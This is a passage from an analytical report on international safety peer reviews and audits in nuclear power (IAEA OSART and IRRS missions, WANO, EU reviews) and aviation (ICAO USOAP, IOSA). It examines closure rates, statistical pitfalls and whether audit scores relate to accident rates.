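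Eighty-seven parties attended the most recent meeting, in April 2026, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French regulator, ASNR. The results tend to be brief and polite. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2026), reports that the meeting recognised four areas of good performance in Switzerland and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts. The Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, reports in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants agreed Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations. The parties adopt the meeting's summary report by consensus, which makes sharp criticism of any one country unlikely.

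The larger weakness is that the country under review supplies the evidence. *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), for example, was written by the US regulator (the NRC) and INPO, the US industry's own safety body. Well-informed readers can spot contradictions and ask difficult questions, but they cannot inspect a plant to find what a report leaves out.

The Convention does not provide for inspectors or sanctions. According to a Swedish background paper by Analysgruppen (2015), its basic idea is to push every country to improve from wherever it starts rather than stop at a formal minimum. This may work for a regulator that cares what its peers think, but it does little in a case like Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces occupy. The British delegation told the 2026 meeting that Russia's presence there was preventing Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory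 control, but the Convention provided no way to restore that control.

### What European law makes compulsory

European Union members cannot simply decline outside review. Directive 2014/87/Euratom amended the Union's 2009 nuclear safety directive, and in Article 8e of the amended text the European Union (2014) sets out three duties:

1. At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its own regulator and national framework and invite an international peer review of "relevant segments" of them.
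2. At least every six years, members must take part in a coordinated review of one technical topic. Each state with relevant installations assesses them and invites all the other members to review the assessment. The first such review had to start in 2017.
3. After an accident that would call for emergency measures outside the site, the state must invite an international peer review "without undue delay".

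After a topical review, states must take appropriate follow-up measures and publish the main results. After the ten-year review, Article 8e requires them only to report the outcome to the other members and the European Commission, and does not expressly require them to act on the findings or publish them. The phrase "relevant segments" also gives states some choice over the ten-year review's scope. Article 8e does not prescribe an IRRS mission, but the IAEA's ten-year cycle fits the interval. Countries without nuclear installations are exempt from several parts of the directive, but not from the ten-year review.

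The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) runs the topical reviews. The first covered reactor ageing and involved 19 countries, three of them outside the European Union. According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, national regulators wrote assessments based on the operators' own, and reviewers, other experts and civil society groups submitted more than 2,300 questions. About 140 experts then discussed the answers at a week-long workshop in May 2018. ENSREG published findings for each country, and the countries drew up action plans.

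The second review, on fire protection, ran from 2021 to 2025 and added site visits. Twenty-two countries took part. The review produced 54 areas for improvement at national level. ENSREG plans a third review for 2027 to 2031.

Outsiders can read the documents and ask the countries questions, which WANO would never allow in its reviews. This openness probably does less harm here, because the reviewers mainly compare technical programmes and depend less on workers admitting mistakes.

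### Who controls each review

| Review | Who starts it | Who chooses the scope | Who reads the result | Who checks the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSART | The operator, through its government | Host and IAEA together | Host, regulator and IAEA; the public after 90 days unless the state objects | A small IAEA team, usually after 12 to 18 months |
| IRRS | The government | IAEA sets ten core modules; the host can ask for exclusions | Host, review team and IAEA; the public after 90 days unless the state objects | An IAEA team after two to four years, if the state asks |
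| WANO | WANO, whose members must host reviews | WANO, through its standard review areas | Host company and WANO | A smaller WANO team after about two years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | The treaty sets a cycle of up to three years | The treaty sets the subjects; each state writes its own report | Other parties; the public where a state publishes | Other parties, from the state's next report |
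| EU topical review | EU law, at least every six years | Member states agree on one topic | Other members, the Commission and the public | Each state must ensure follow-up, within a process that ENSREG coordinates |

A follow-up IRRS mission takes place only if the state requests it. The IAEA encourages governments to request the follow-up together with the initial mission, but a government that did not, and has done little since, can avoid a second critical report by never asking. The countries that host follow-ups may therefore be the ones with more progress to show, which limits how far readers can trust the published record of corrections.

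## Whether hosts act on the findings

Hosts act on most findings, but they finish the work less often than the best-known figures suggest. By the follow-up visit, plants have fully resolved about half their OSART findings. Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom had closed 60 to 70 per cent of their IRRS findings after roughly three to five years. In aviation, average audit scores rose by about six points between 2014 and 2024, mostly because states improved their laws, organisation, training and guidance.

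### How much nuclear plants finish

The IAEA analysed 35 OSART follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found over 95 per cent of findings "resolved or in satisfactory progress". It concluded that operators act promptly.

The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* reports on 14 follow-up visits, which covered 228 findings. Reviewers judged that 52 per cent of the findings had been resolved, 46 per cent showed satisfactory progress and 2 per cent showed insufficient progress.

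Eighteen months to two years after the mission, plants had resolved 55 per cent of suggestions but only 47 per cent of recommendations. The IAEA considers this reasonable, because recommendations usually concern more significant problems and can take longer to resolve. But the unresolved recommendations concern failures to meet the agency's standards.

"Satisfactory progress" is also partly a forecast, and no later visit routinely checks whether it came true. OSART teams found that 5 of the 15 plants they reviewed between 2016 and 2018 did not always define their own corrective actions properly or complete them on time. A plant may do better with an international team's findings, since its senior managers and regulator have both heard them, but some of the 46 per cent will probably not be resolved on time.

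Individual plants can do better than the average. The Belgian regulator, FANC (2026), reports that a review of the Tihange 3 reactor in spring 2023 produced 14 findings. By October 2024 the plant had resolved ten and made satisfactory progress on the other four.

Two plant managers say the missions influenced what they did. Dan Bigu, site vice president at Romania's Cernavoda plant, told the IAEA that the plant sometimes did more than the reviewers had recommended. Randy Lockwood of Canada's Pickering plant credited its improvements "in part" to the 2016 mission. Both were quoted in an IAEA article promoting the service, but it is probably fair to credit such changes partly to the missions, as Lockwood did.

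The closure rate covers only plants that had a follow-up. By the end of 2018, the IAEA had carried out 204 OSART missions and 141 follow-ups. Part of the difference comes from missions before 1989, when follow-ups became standard, and from missions too recent to have had one. But some plants may not have invited one, since the IAEA says only that hosts "generally" do.

This gap used to be much larger. In *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted only 11 follow-up reviews after 34 missions. IAEA officials expected plants to make the improvements, but the agency had no detailed first-hand knowledge of whether they all did. The GAO wanted the IAEA to follow up routinely, and later recorded that the agency was doing so. There is therefore much less evidence for claims about how hosts responded to the earliest missions than for the recent figures.

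### Regulators often need someone else to act

In October 2019 an IRRS team gave the United Kingdom 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. A follow-up team of senior regulators and IAEA staff visited in January 2024 and closed 19 of the recommendations and ten of the suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*.

The team also made four new recommendations and two new suggestions on the topics of the first mission, which left the country with 20 open findings at the end of the follow-up. Some regulatory bodies could not recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, and this was affecting their work. The team recommended pay reform where necessary.

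Seven of the original recommendations related directly or indirectly to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the main British nuclear regulator. The team closed all seven, according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). The rest of the British system, including government departments and other regulators, closed 12 of its 17. Seven is a small number, but the difference makes sense because changes such as pay reform need ministers to agree.

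An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission to Belgium in June 2023 made 17 recommendations, which address failures to meet IAEA requirements, and 15 suggestions, which are optional improvements. The follow-up team in March 2026 closed 14 of the suggestions but only 8 of the recommendations.

The follow-up team praised FANC for winning the employment ministry's support on one of the first mission's findings, about occupational safety. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium’s Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026), this had led to "planned coordinated actions" to protect pregnant and breastfeeding workers. The ministry's agreement to act was progress, but almost three years after the finding, the protection was still only planned. In slides for the nuclear convention's April 2026 meeting, FANC (2026) also listed its financing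 model as ongoing work and apparently linked it to a recommendation from the IRRS follow-up.

Canada and Germany also show how much closure rates vary. The Canadian figures come from the *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report* published by the CNSC, the country's nuclear regulator, and the German figures come from Nuclear Engineering International.

| Host | First mission | Follow-up | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed | All findings closed |
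|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October 2019 | January 2024 | 19 of 24 | 10 of 19 | 67% |
| Belgium | June 2023 | March 2026 | 8 of 17 | 14 of 15 | 69% |
| Canada | 2019 | June 2024 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Germany | 2019 | 2023 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 25 | 94% |

Germany's result is impressive, but both of its missions left out transport, radiation sources, and public and medical exposure. A narrower review probably involves fewer ministries and gives the regulator more control over the outcome. Findings can also be closed before the work on them is finished. In Spain, the follow-up team found that the government and regulator had adequately addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, this total includes findings closed on the basis of progress.

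OSART and IRRS count success differently, so these figures do not show that plants respond better than regulators. OSART's 98 per cent includes all findings with satisfactory progress, while an IRRS team can leave a finding open even if the host has done a good deal of work on it. If only resolved findings count, the OSART rate is 52 per cent, lower than that of any country in the table, although plants also have less time before their follow-up.

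### Ten years of aviation scores

ICAO found that the average effective implementation score of 159 states rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. The gain varied widely among the eight elements of oversight.

| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | 4.4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 9.1 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | 11.8 |
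| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 14.7 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | 7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | 4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | 2.0 |

The gain averaged 9.6 points for elements 1 to 5 and 3.7 points for elements 6 to 8. The first five elements contain half of the questions on the 2020 list but account for about 69 per cent of the total rise when each element's gain is weighted by its number of questions.

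The gains behind the global average also vary widely by region. The gains in the next table are simple averages across the elements in each group, calculated from ICAO's regional charts.

| ICAO region | Gain, elements 1 to 5 | Gain, elements 6 to 8 | Elements 6 to 8 in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Central Africa | +22.2 | +13.4 | 34.2 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | +21.7 | +14.5 | 35.0 |
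| Middle East | +11.9 | +6.6 | 63.1 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | +7.4 | +1.3 | 75.4 |
| Asia and Pacific | +5.8 | +2.4 | 62.5 |
| South America | +5.0 | −1.5 | 69.3 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | +1.4 | −4.1 | 65.4 |

African states made large gains in inspection and enforcement as well as in laws and manuals. All three implementation elements fell in both American regions. ICAO's global average therefore combines some regions that are catching up and others that are stagnating or declining.

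ICAO's second comparison follows states from one audit to the next. Of 89 repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, 50 raised the state's score, by 20.76 points on average, and 39 lowered it, by 15.34. The net gain per audit is:

(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) ÷ 89 = (1,038.0 − 598.3) ÷ 89 = 4.94 points

Much of this average comes from four audits that each raised scores by 50 points or more and together contributed at least 200 of the net 440 points. Without them, the average gain would be below three points. The median audit raised the score by less than five points.

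In 47 of the 89 audits, the score changed by about 15 points or more, rising in 26 and falling in 21. Some authorities may have improved or deteriorated sharply between visits, but scores would also swing like this if auditors differed in strictness or if validations between audits left some scores too high. The data support a modest average improvement, but a government that has had one audit cannot assume the next will go better.

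### The programmes mark their own work

The IAEA organises the follow-up missions, calculates the closure rate and presents it as evidence that its service works. In its 2016 to 2018 results, it wrote that the follow-ups "demonstrated the effectiveness of the OSART service". ICAO likewise runs the audits, sets the questions and interprets the trend.

Follow-up results can be biased even if everyone is honest. The IAEA needs invitations, and a reputation for severe follow-ups could discourage states from hosting missions. Most OSART reviewers work at other plants, which may be reviewed themselves. People who wrote a recommendation also want to believe that it did some good.

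The IAEA can answer that its teams do withhold credit. The team that praised Belgium's "strong commitment and professionalism" also left nine of its 17 recommendations open, and OSART teams did not rate 48 per cent of findings as resolved. ICAO can point to the 39 audits that lowered scores, which would be unexpected if the programme were designed to make itself or its members look good.

This is a good defence of the strictest category in each programme but a weaker one of the broader totals. OSART teams rated progress as satisfactory on about 105 findings and insufficient on only four or five. With so few insufficient ratings, it is hard to tell whether plants almost always perform well or reviewers almost always give them the benefit of the doubt, so the 52 per cent is the safer figure to use.

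The IAEA could test how reliable its follow-up ratings are by checking how often a later team, with none of the original reviewers, found the same weakness that an earlier follow-up had marked as resolved. Many plants must have hosted more than one mission, because the agency's 204 missions by the end of 2018 had gone to 116 plants.

### Willing hosts may be better hosts

Voluntary reviews attract willing hosts, and in 1991 GAO reported that those hosts also chose which reactors OSART teams reviewed. An official told GAO that hosts could pick their "best" ones. The teams had reviewed 61 of the world's 412 operating reactors, but none of the 16 Chernobyl-type reactors then running in the Soviet Union. GAO wanted the IAEA to have more say in choosing reactors, but later noted that the US State Department opposed this.

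Two years later, GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation and safety* concluded that the programme had not been fully effective. It was voluntary, and states had not requested reviews of all the reactors with serious problems. Even a high rate of resolved findings at the plants that teams visited would have shown little about the problem reactors that were not reviewed.

The IAEA's best reply is that its missions now reach many more countries. OSART teams had worked in 36 countries by the end of 2018, up from 19 in 1991, and follow-up visits from 2016 to 2018 included the Kola and Novovoronezh plants in Russia. European Union members must also accept an outside review of their regulators every ten years.

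Belgium, which was required to accept outside review, closed a larger share of its findings than Canada, which was not. Two countries are too few to settle whether only countries that volunteer for review act on the findings, but this comparison does not support that idea. The argument is weaker for follow-ups, because Belgium and the United Kingdom both requested theirs.

The doubt hardly applies to aviation, where ICAO sets the audit schedule and the ten-year trend covers 159 of its 193 member states. The 34 missing states still matter, since auditors may have been unable to visit some of them because their oversight was too weak or the country was too dangerous.

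### Easier findings close first

If hosts start with whatever is cheap or within their control, a closure rate will overstate how much of the danger they have removed. The slower rise in aviation surveillance and enforcement fits this pattern, as do ICAO's scores by subject. Legislation and the organisation of the aviation authority each rose by more than 11 points in the decade. Accident investigation started lowest and gained only 2.6 points, and ICAO reports that many states still lack the laws, procedures, staff and money for it.

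The later start of audits in accident investigation cannot be the main reason for the poor progress there. ICAO notes that its audits began covering investigation only in 2005, six years after subjects such as airworthiness, which may affect the results. But the audits also began covering air navigation that year, and it gained 9.5 points.

Doing the paperwork first is reasonable, because inspectors need legal powers before they can enter a hangar and training before they can judge what they find there. On this view, implementation scores will catch up once the foundations are in place. The regional figures give this limited support. In Africa, the two sets of scores rose together. But South American states already averaged about 71 per cent on elements 1 to 5 in 2014, and their implementation scores fell slightly over the next ten years. Better foundations may be necessary, but they evidently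 aren't enough to improve inspection.

The nuclear figures are mixed. Belgium closed far more of its suggestions than its recommendations, and OSART plants also resolved somewhat more of their suggestions. The United Kingdom closed 79 per cent of its recommendations but only 53 per cent of its suggestions, as a host should if it takes the IAEA's grading seriously. Hosts do not always favour the easier findings, so closure rates are useful only when given separately for recommendations and suggestions.

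### Low scores tend to rise anyway

A very low score is often partly bad luck, and the next score is likely to be higher even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose ten states all deserve a score of 60, but differences between audit teams give five of them 55 and the other five 65. If ICAO sends new teams only to the five low-scoring states, and those states then score 60 on average, the programme will appear to have raised oversight by five points.

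ICAO considers earlier results when it decides which states to visit, so some of the 4.94-point gain in repeat audits may be regression to the mean. The wide swings in scores between audits make this more likely, because regression to the mean is larger when chance has more influence on the scores.

However, chance cannot easily explain the whole record. Luck tends to cancel out across a group of states, and each of the two African regions has 24 members, so their gains of more than 20 points on elements 1 to 5 are much too large to be luck. Chance should also affect all parts of the audit. Element 4 (staff qualifications and training) had the lowest score in 2014 and gained the most, but element 8 (resolving known safety problems) had the second-lowest and gained the least. More likely, states put more effort into training and qualifications than into resolving known problems, or found it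 easier to show auditors the results.

ICAO could separate luck from improvement by publishing score changes for states it picked for reasons unrelated to their earlier results, such as regional balance. This problem does not affect the nuclear closure rates in the same way, because follow-up teams revisit particular findings rather than rescore the whole plant or regulator.

### New questions can change a score overnight

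In January 2022, Thailand's ICAO score fell from 66.08 to 61.60 per cent without a new audit. ICAO had replaced the 2017 edition of its audit questions with the 2020 edition, which affected all states' scores, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025). The 4.48-point drop is more than two-thirds of the global gain that ICAO reports over ten years.

ICAO acknowledges that the effect differs from state to state. It argues that recalculated scores better reflect a state's current oversight, which is fair, since auditors should not keep asking about outdated standards. The true improvement since 2014 was larger than 6.2 points if the new list lowered most states' scores, as it did Thailand's, and smaller if it raised them.

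The repeat-audit figures have the same weakness whenever the list of questions changed between two audits. Even so, a change as large as Thailand's would account for only a small part of the rises and falls of 15 points or more. ICAO could remove most of the doubt by publishing a second trend based only on questions that stayed the same throughout the decade.

IRRS follow-ups avoid the problem because they use the same standards as the first mission, but successive full missions could become harder to compare. At a workshop in October 2023, participants wanted narrower missions, focused on known gaps, for countries that had already hosted two full ones, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. The agency had also cut the number of self-assessment questions by 75 per cent. Both changes should save regulators a lot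 of work, but the closure rate for a short list of persistent problems will not be comparable with the rate from a full review.

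## Whether states with better audit scores have fewer air accidents

States with higher audit scores tend to have fewer air accidents and deaths, but this does not mean that the audits made them safer. A competent, well-funded government is likely to satisfy auditors, and its airlines are likely to be safer whether or not anyone audits it.

### ICAO's correlation

A single sentence in ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) reports that the effective implementation (EI) score "was shown to correlate with accident rates" at a conference in 2010. The report gives no coefficient, so readers cannot tell how close the relationship was, and it does not mention any adjustment for wealth or traffic. *Monitoring Safety* (Werfelman, 2012), a trade magazine article, repeats the claim without adding data. An ICAO manual describes the correlation as strong.

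According to an ICAO working paper, the organization divides accidents by flights to get global and regional accident rates, which it can then combine with audit results to look for a correlation between the two. Comparing regions is a weak test because there are so few of them. The next table uses the 2011 report's figures for scheduled flights in 2010, with the last column calculated from them.

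| Region | Flights (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.0 | 17 | 16.8 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.0 | 16 | 5.4 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Oceania | 1.1 | 5 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Europe | 7.3 | 24 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| North America | 10.6 | 35 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia | 7.6 | 24 | 3.1 | 9 | 1.2 |

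Africa had the lowest average audit score, 41 per cent, and by far the highest accident rate. North America averaged 93 per cent and had a low accident rate, but Asia's rate was slightly lower even though its average score was more than 20 points below North America's. Asia looks much worse if only fatal accidents are counted. The regional link between audit scores and accident rates therefore depends heavily on Africa and on which accidents are counted.

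ICAO also warns that accident rates swing widely where there is little traffic. One more accident in Oceania would have raised its rate from 4.8 to 5.7. The same report shows that busier states tend to score higher on audits, so a comparison of states could partly reflect the size of their aviation markets.

The global trend gave ICAO's case little support at the time. Donoghue (2010) quotes Nancy Graham, then head of ICAO's Air Navigation Bureau, telling the 2010 conference that results had been "mixed". Fatal accidents and deaths had fallen over ten years, but ICAO's safety plan had been less successful at significantly reducing the accident rate. The rate was 4.2 per million flights in 2005, 4.0 in 2010 and, according to ICAO's *2012 Safety Report* (2012), 4.2 again in 2011. By the end of 2010, auditors had visited states accounting for 99 per cent of the traffic.

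The audits may have helped to keep the global accident rate flat when it would otherwise have risen. In 2010 flights grew by about 10 per cent in Africa and 13 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, the two regions with the highest accident rates, and fell slightly in North America. A shift like this raises the global rate even if no region becomes more dangerous.

### A projection that assumes no other progress

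ICAO's chart of actual and projected fatal accidents overstates the effect of the audits. The projection holds the accident rate at its lowest level from before the audits, so much of the gap between projected and actual accidents would exist without them.

Suppose the world had 20 million flights in 1999 and one fatal accident per million, or 20 accidents. Over the next 25 years flights double, while better aircraft and training cut the rate by 3 per cent a year, as they might have done anyway. ICAO's method would project 40 accidents for the last year. The actual number would be:

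40 × 0.97²⁵ = 18.7

In this invented example the audits did nothing, yet the chart would show them apparently preventing about 21 accidents a year.

ICAO describes the fall in fatal accidents as a trend from 1975 to 2024 and gives technology part of the credit. The first 24 years of that trend came before the audits. It would be fairer to project the earlier decline in the accident rate forward and check whether the actual decline became steeper after 1999. Even a clear break would have other possible explanations, since the American assessments had begun in 1992 and airlines were adopting new safety equipment throughout the period.

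More recent figures show no obvious effect from rising scores. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports an average of 1.31 accidents per million flights for 2016 to 2025 and 1.27 for 2021 to 2025 (IATA 2026). IATA counts accidents differently from ICAO, so these rates are not comparable with those above. If the six-point rise in the average ICAO score between 2014 and 2024 had cut accidents sharply and quickly, the global rate would probably have fallen further.

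### What happens after allowing for wealth

Tyler Spence compared states more carefully than ICAO did. His master's thesis at Purdue University, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013), found that states complying with more of ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates in commercial aviation. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial operations. A later paper with the same title (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) again found a relationship between compliance and deaths, and found that fatality rates also varied with GDP and population.

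The 2015 article used negative binomial regression, a method for outcomes that come as counts, such as deaths. Ordinary regression fits a straight line, which can predict fewer than zero deaths. Count models avoid this by working with the logarithm of the expected number. A simple version for this problem would be:

ln(expected deaths) = ln(flights) + a + b × compliance + c × income + d × population

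The coefficient b measures how deaths differ between states with the same traffic, income and population but different compliance. If b were −0.02, for example, each extra percentage point of compliance would go with about 2 per cent fewer deaths, and ten extra points with about 18 per cent fewer.

The negative binomial version allows for very uneven counts, such as a country having no deaths for nine years and 150 in the tenth. With a simpler model, such swings would look like stronger evidence than they are.

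Spence's results make it less likely that the correlation merely reflects differences between rich and poor countries, but they don't show whether audits change anything. A state's compliance may be high because auditors pressed it to improve, or because it had good inspectors long before the audit. A statistically significant difference can also be small if the data are good enough.

Deaths are also a poor measure for this purpose. The number of people killed in a crash depends a lot on the size of the aircraft, which has little to do with the quality of government inspection. According to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), two crashes accounted for over 77 per cent of all deaths on board in 2025. In its 2012 report, ICAO would not call a sharp fall in deaths a trend because the figure was too volatile.

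Weak reporting could hide some of the benefit of good oversight. A state that investigates accidents poorly may also record fewer minor ones, which would make it look safer than it is. This is one good reason to count deaths, since a fatal airliner crash is hard to conceal.

### Capable governments may do well at both

Income is only a rough guide to how well a government works. An oil-rich country can still have a civil aviation authority full of political appointees. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) tests the connection more directly by comparing ICAO scores with two of the Worldwide Governance Indicators. These are "government effectiveness", which covers matters such as the quality of public services and the civil service, and "regulatory quality", which concerns a government's ability to make and carry out sound rules for business.

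The study found a relationship between governance, particularly government effectiveness, and ICAO audit scores. It used structural equation modelling, which treats a quality that cannot be measured directly, such as government effectiveness, as the common cause of several measurable indicators. The model then estimates how strongly that quality is related to the audit score.

An effective government improves air safety in many ways that have nothing to do with an audit. It may build better runways, pay its air traffic controllers on time and have courts that can force a bankrupt airline to stop flying. A state with such a government will have a high audit score and a low accident rate, so the two would be correlated even if the audits did nothing to improve safety.

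Comparing states with equally effective governments to address this could remove too much, because safety oversight is part of what effective governments do well. If good government prevents accidents mainly by sending competent inspectors to airlines, the comparison will hide much of the benefit of inspection. In that case, the audit score may accurately measure oversight that prevents accidents, even though the audit did not create that oversight.

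### Following the same airlines over time

A study that follows the same airlines for many years can deal with some of these problems. In *Flying safe*, Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025) examined 372 airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. They mainly studied company boards and chief executives, but also tested the effect of each country's laws, law enforcement and air transport infrastructure. Airlines based in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better infrastructure had fewer accidents.

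The researchers counted each airline's accidents in each year and related them to conditions in the previous year. They left out hijackings, other crimes and collisions with wildlife because these are poor evidence of an airline's safety practice, and they controlled for the airline's financial health. They also compared each airline with itself in other years and adjusted for changes that affected all airlines in the same year. Permanent differences between countries, such as mountains, and worldwide improvements in aircraft therefore cannot explain the results.

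This is better evidence that stronger public institutions go with safer flying than a single comparison between states would be. However, the study did not use ICAO scores, so it does not test USOAP. Other things can also improve at the same time as institutions. For example, a country with a fast-growing economy may get better courts and newer aircraft in the same few years, and some of the safety gain from the aircraft would then be wrongly attributed to the courts.

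The sample probably also favours established companies, because it includes only airlines that are listed, or whose parent is listed, in a commercial database of company boards. Small private carriers in countries with few inspectors are less likely to be listed, and government oversight may matter most for those airlines.

### The audit that airlines pass themselves

IATA's Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) examines airlines instead of governments. Airlines that pass it join a public registry. IOSA is separate from IASA, the US rating of foreign aviation authorities.

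In 2025, airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to TTR Weekly. In an earlier fact sheet, IATA says this kind of gap demonstrates the audit's "positive results". The 2025 gap is too large to be chance. If both groups had been equally safe, airlines outside the registry would have had about 11 of the year's 51 accidents, but they had 21.

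But airlines on the registry differ from the rest in more ways than having passed the audit. Every IATA member that can undergo the audit is on the registry, and members include most of the world's large international carriers. Members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and non-members had 3.09, a wider gap than the one between airlines on the registry and the rest. The accident counts and rates make it possible to estimate how often audited airlines outside IATA had accidents.

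| Group in 2025 | Accidents | Flights (millions, calculated) | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 21 | 29.0 | 0.72 |
| Airlines outside IATA | 30 | 9.7 | 3.09 |
| Airlines on the IOSA registry | 30 | 30.5 | 0.98 |
| Airlines not on the registry | 21 | 8.2 | 2.55 |
| On the registry but outside IATA (by subtraction) | 9 | 1.5 | About 6 |

The last row is approximate because a few IATA members cannot undergo the audit. Still, audited airlines outside IATA appear to have had more than twice the accident rate of airlines with no IOSA audit in 2025. The registry's low overall rate came from IATA's members.

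The same subtraction gives only one accident for this group in each of 2023 and 2024, so 2025 may have been an unlucky year, and its figure does not show that the audit makes airlines more dangerous. The headline gap is very weak evidence about IOSA's own effect. A better test would compare the change in each airline's record after it joined the registry with the change over the same period at similar airlines that joined later.

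### Why one country's accidents reveal so little

Most governments want to know whether their own country has become safer, and accident counts are especially poor at answering that. Consider a state with 200,000 departures a year and an underlying rate of three accidents per million. It can expect 0.6 accidents a year, or three in five years. The Poisson formula gives the probability of each possible number when accidents are rare and independent:

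P(k accidents) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of accidents and k is the actual number. Khadivar and colleagues compared this model with the negative binomial on their airline data and found that the first fitted the accident counts adequately.

Suppose auditors visit, the state changes nothing, and the expected number stays at three. The chance of having one accident or none in the next five years is:

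e^(−3) × (1 + 3) = 0.199, or about 20 per cent

If the state instead halves its accident rate, the expected number falls to 1.5:

e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5) = 0.558, or about 56 per cent

Even with no improvement in safety, a state has a one in five chance of having only one accident in five years, which may tempt a minister to announce success. A state that has halved its accident rate still has a 44 per cent chance of two or more accidents in that time, and may abandon a reform that is working.

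A researcher would need about 46 expected accidents before the change and 23 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved accident rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would take more than 75 years of data from this state before the change and more than 75 years after it.

Regional accident rates also vary a lot from year to year. IATA (2026) reports that the rate for African airlines fell from 12.13 per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, when they had seven accidents. Two or three more accidents would have removed most of that improvement.

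The true effect of an audit is also likely to be much smaller than a halving. AeroSafety World reports an IATA analysis that found deficient government oversight contributed to 33 per cent of accidents over five years. If that figure is right, perfect oversight everywhere might prevent up to a third of accidents, and a rise of a few points in an audit score would prevent far fewer. Detecting a 10 per cent fall would take nearly 1,500 accidents before the change and more than 1,300 after it. At IATA's average of 48 accidents a year worldwide, that is about 30 years of accidents before the change and about as many after it.

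The lack of a clear effect in the accident record is therefore weak evidence against the audits. They could prevent several crashes a decade, which would easily justify their cost, without a noticeable change in the totals.

### Pakistan and Indonesia

Pakistan's reported audit score for 2020 was 75 per cent, above even the 2024 world average of 68.7 per cent. In May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines jet crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. In June the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's pilots had paid someone else to sit their licensing exams. A later official review cleared many of them but confirmed that some licences were fraudulent. In July 2020 the FAA lowered Pakistan to Category 2.

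The crash alone would be weak evidence about the score, since a single accident can happen anywhere. The licences are a bigger problem, because checking that pilots are qualified is a central task of safety oversight, and ICAO audits it in detail. Auditors can confirm that a state has an exam procedure and read a sample of its records, but the records may look normal even if officials let another person sit the exam. An audit that relies on a state's own evidence is poorly suited to finding fraud by that state's officials.

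Pakistan's case shows that a state can score above average and still have a serious failure in one area, so a government should not treat an above-average score as a reason to stop looking for problems. A state that scores 75 per cent has still failed a quarter of the questions, and ICAO never meant the score as a guarantee.

Indonesia is a better test of whether a rising score predicts fewer crashes. After two fatal crashes in early 2007, the United States lowered Indonesia's safety rating and the European Union banned all its airlines. Indonesia's ICAO score was still about 50 per cent in the mid-2010s. It rose to about 80 per cent after an ICAO validation mission in October 2017.

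Indonesian airlines had two crashes that each killed more than 50 people in the four years before that mission, AirAsia in 2014 and Trigana Air in 2015. They had two more in the four years after it, Lion Air in 2018 and Sriwijaya Air in 2021. The number of major crashes therefore did not change after the 30-point rise.

The improvement could still have been real. If the true risk had halved, from two expected crashes in four years to one, there would still have been a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The crashes also had causes well beyond Indonesian oversight. Investigators of the Lion Air crash, which killed all 189 people on board, found faults in the crew's response and in maintenance, which Indonesia's regulator could have done more about. They also found faults in Boeing's design of the 737 MAX and in its American certification.

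The 80 per cent still deserves some caution, since it came from a validation mission and not a full audit.

### A study that could settle the question

ICAO does not audit every state in the same year, and a researcher could use this to separate the effect of audits from worldwide improvements. If audits work, safety should improve in the states that auditors have just visited before it improves in similar states still waiting for a visit. A suitable model would be:

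ln(expected accidents) = ln(flights) + state effect + year effect + effect of years since the audit

The state effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as difficult terrain, and the year effect removes changes that reach every country together, such as safer aircraft, leaving the change that follows an audit. If accidents were already falling faster in the audited states before the visit, that would show that audited and unaudited states were not comparable.

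The main difficulty is that ICAO picks states partly by risk. If it visits a state after a run of bad years, accidents will probably fall anyway through regression to the mean. States also start fixing problems before the team arrives. ICAO publishes a provisional activity plan each June and updates it each January, so a researcher could start counting accidents from the date a state first appeared in the plan.

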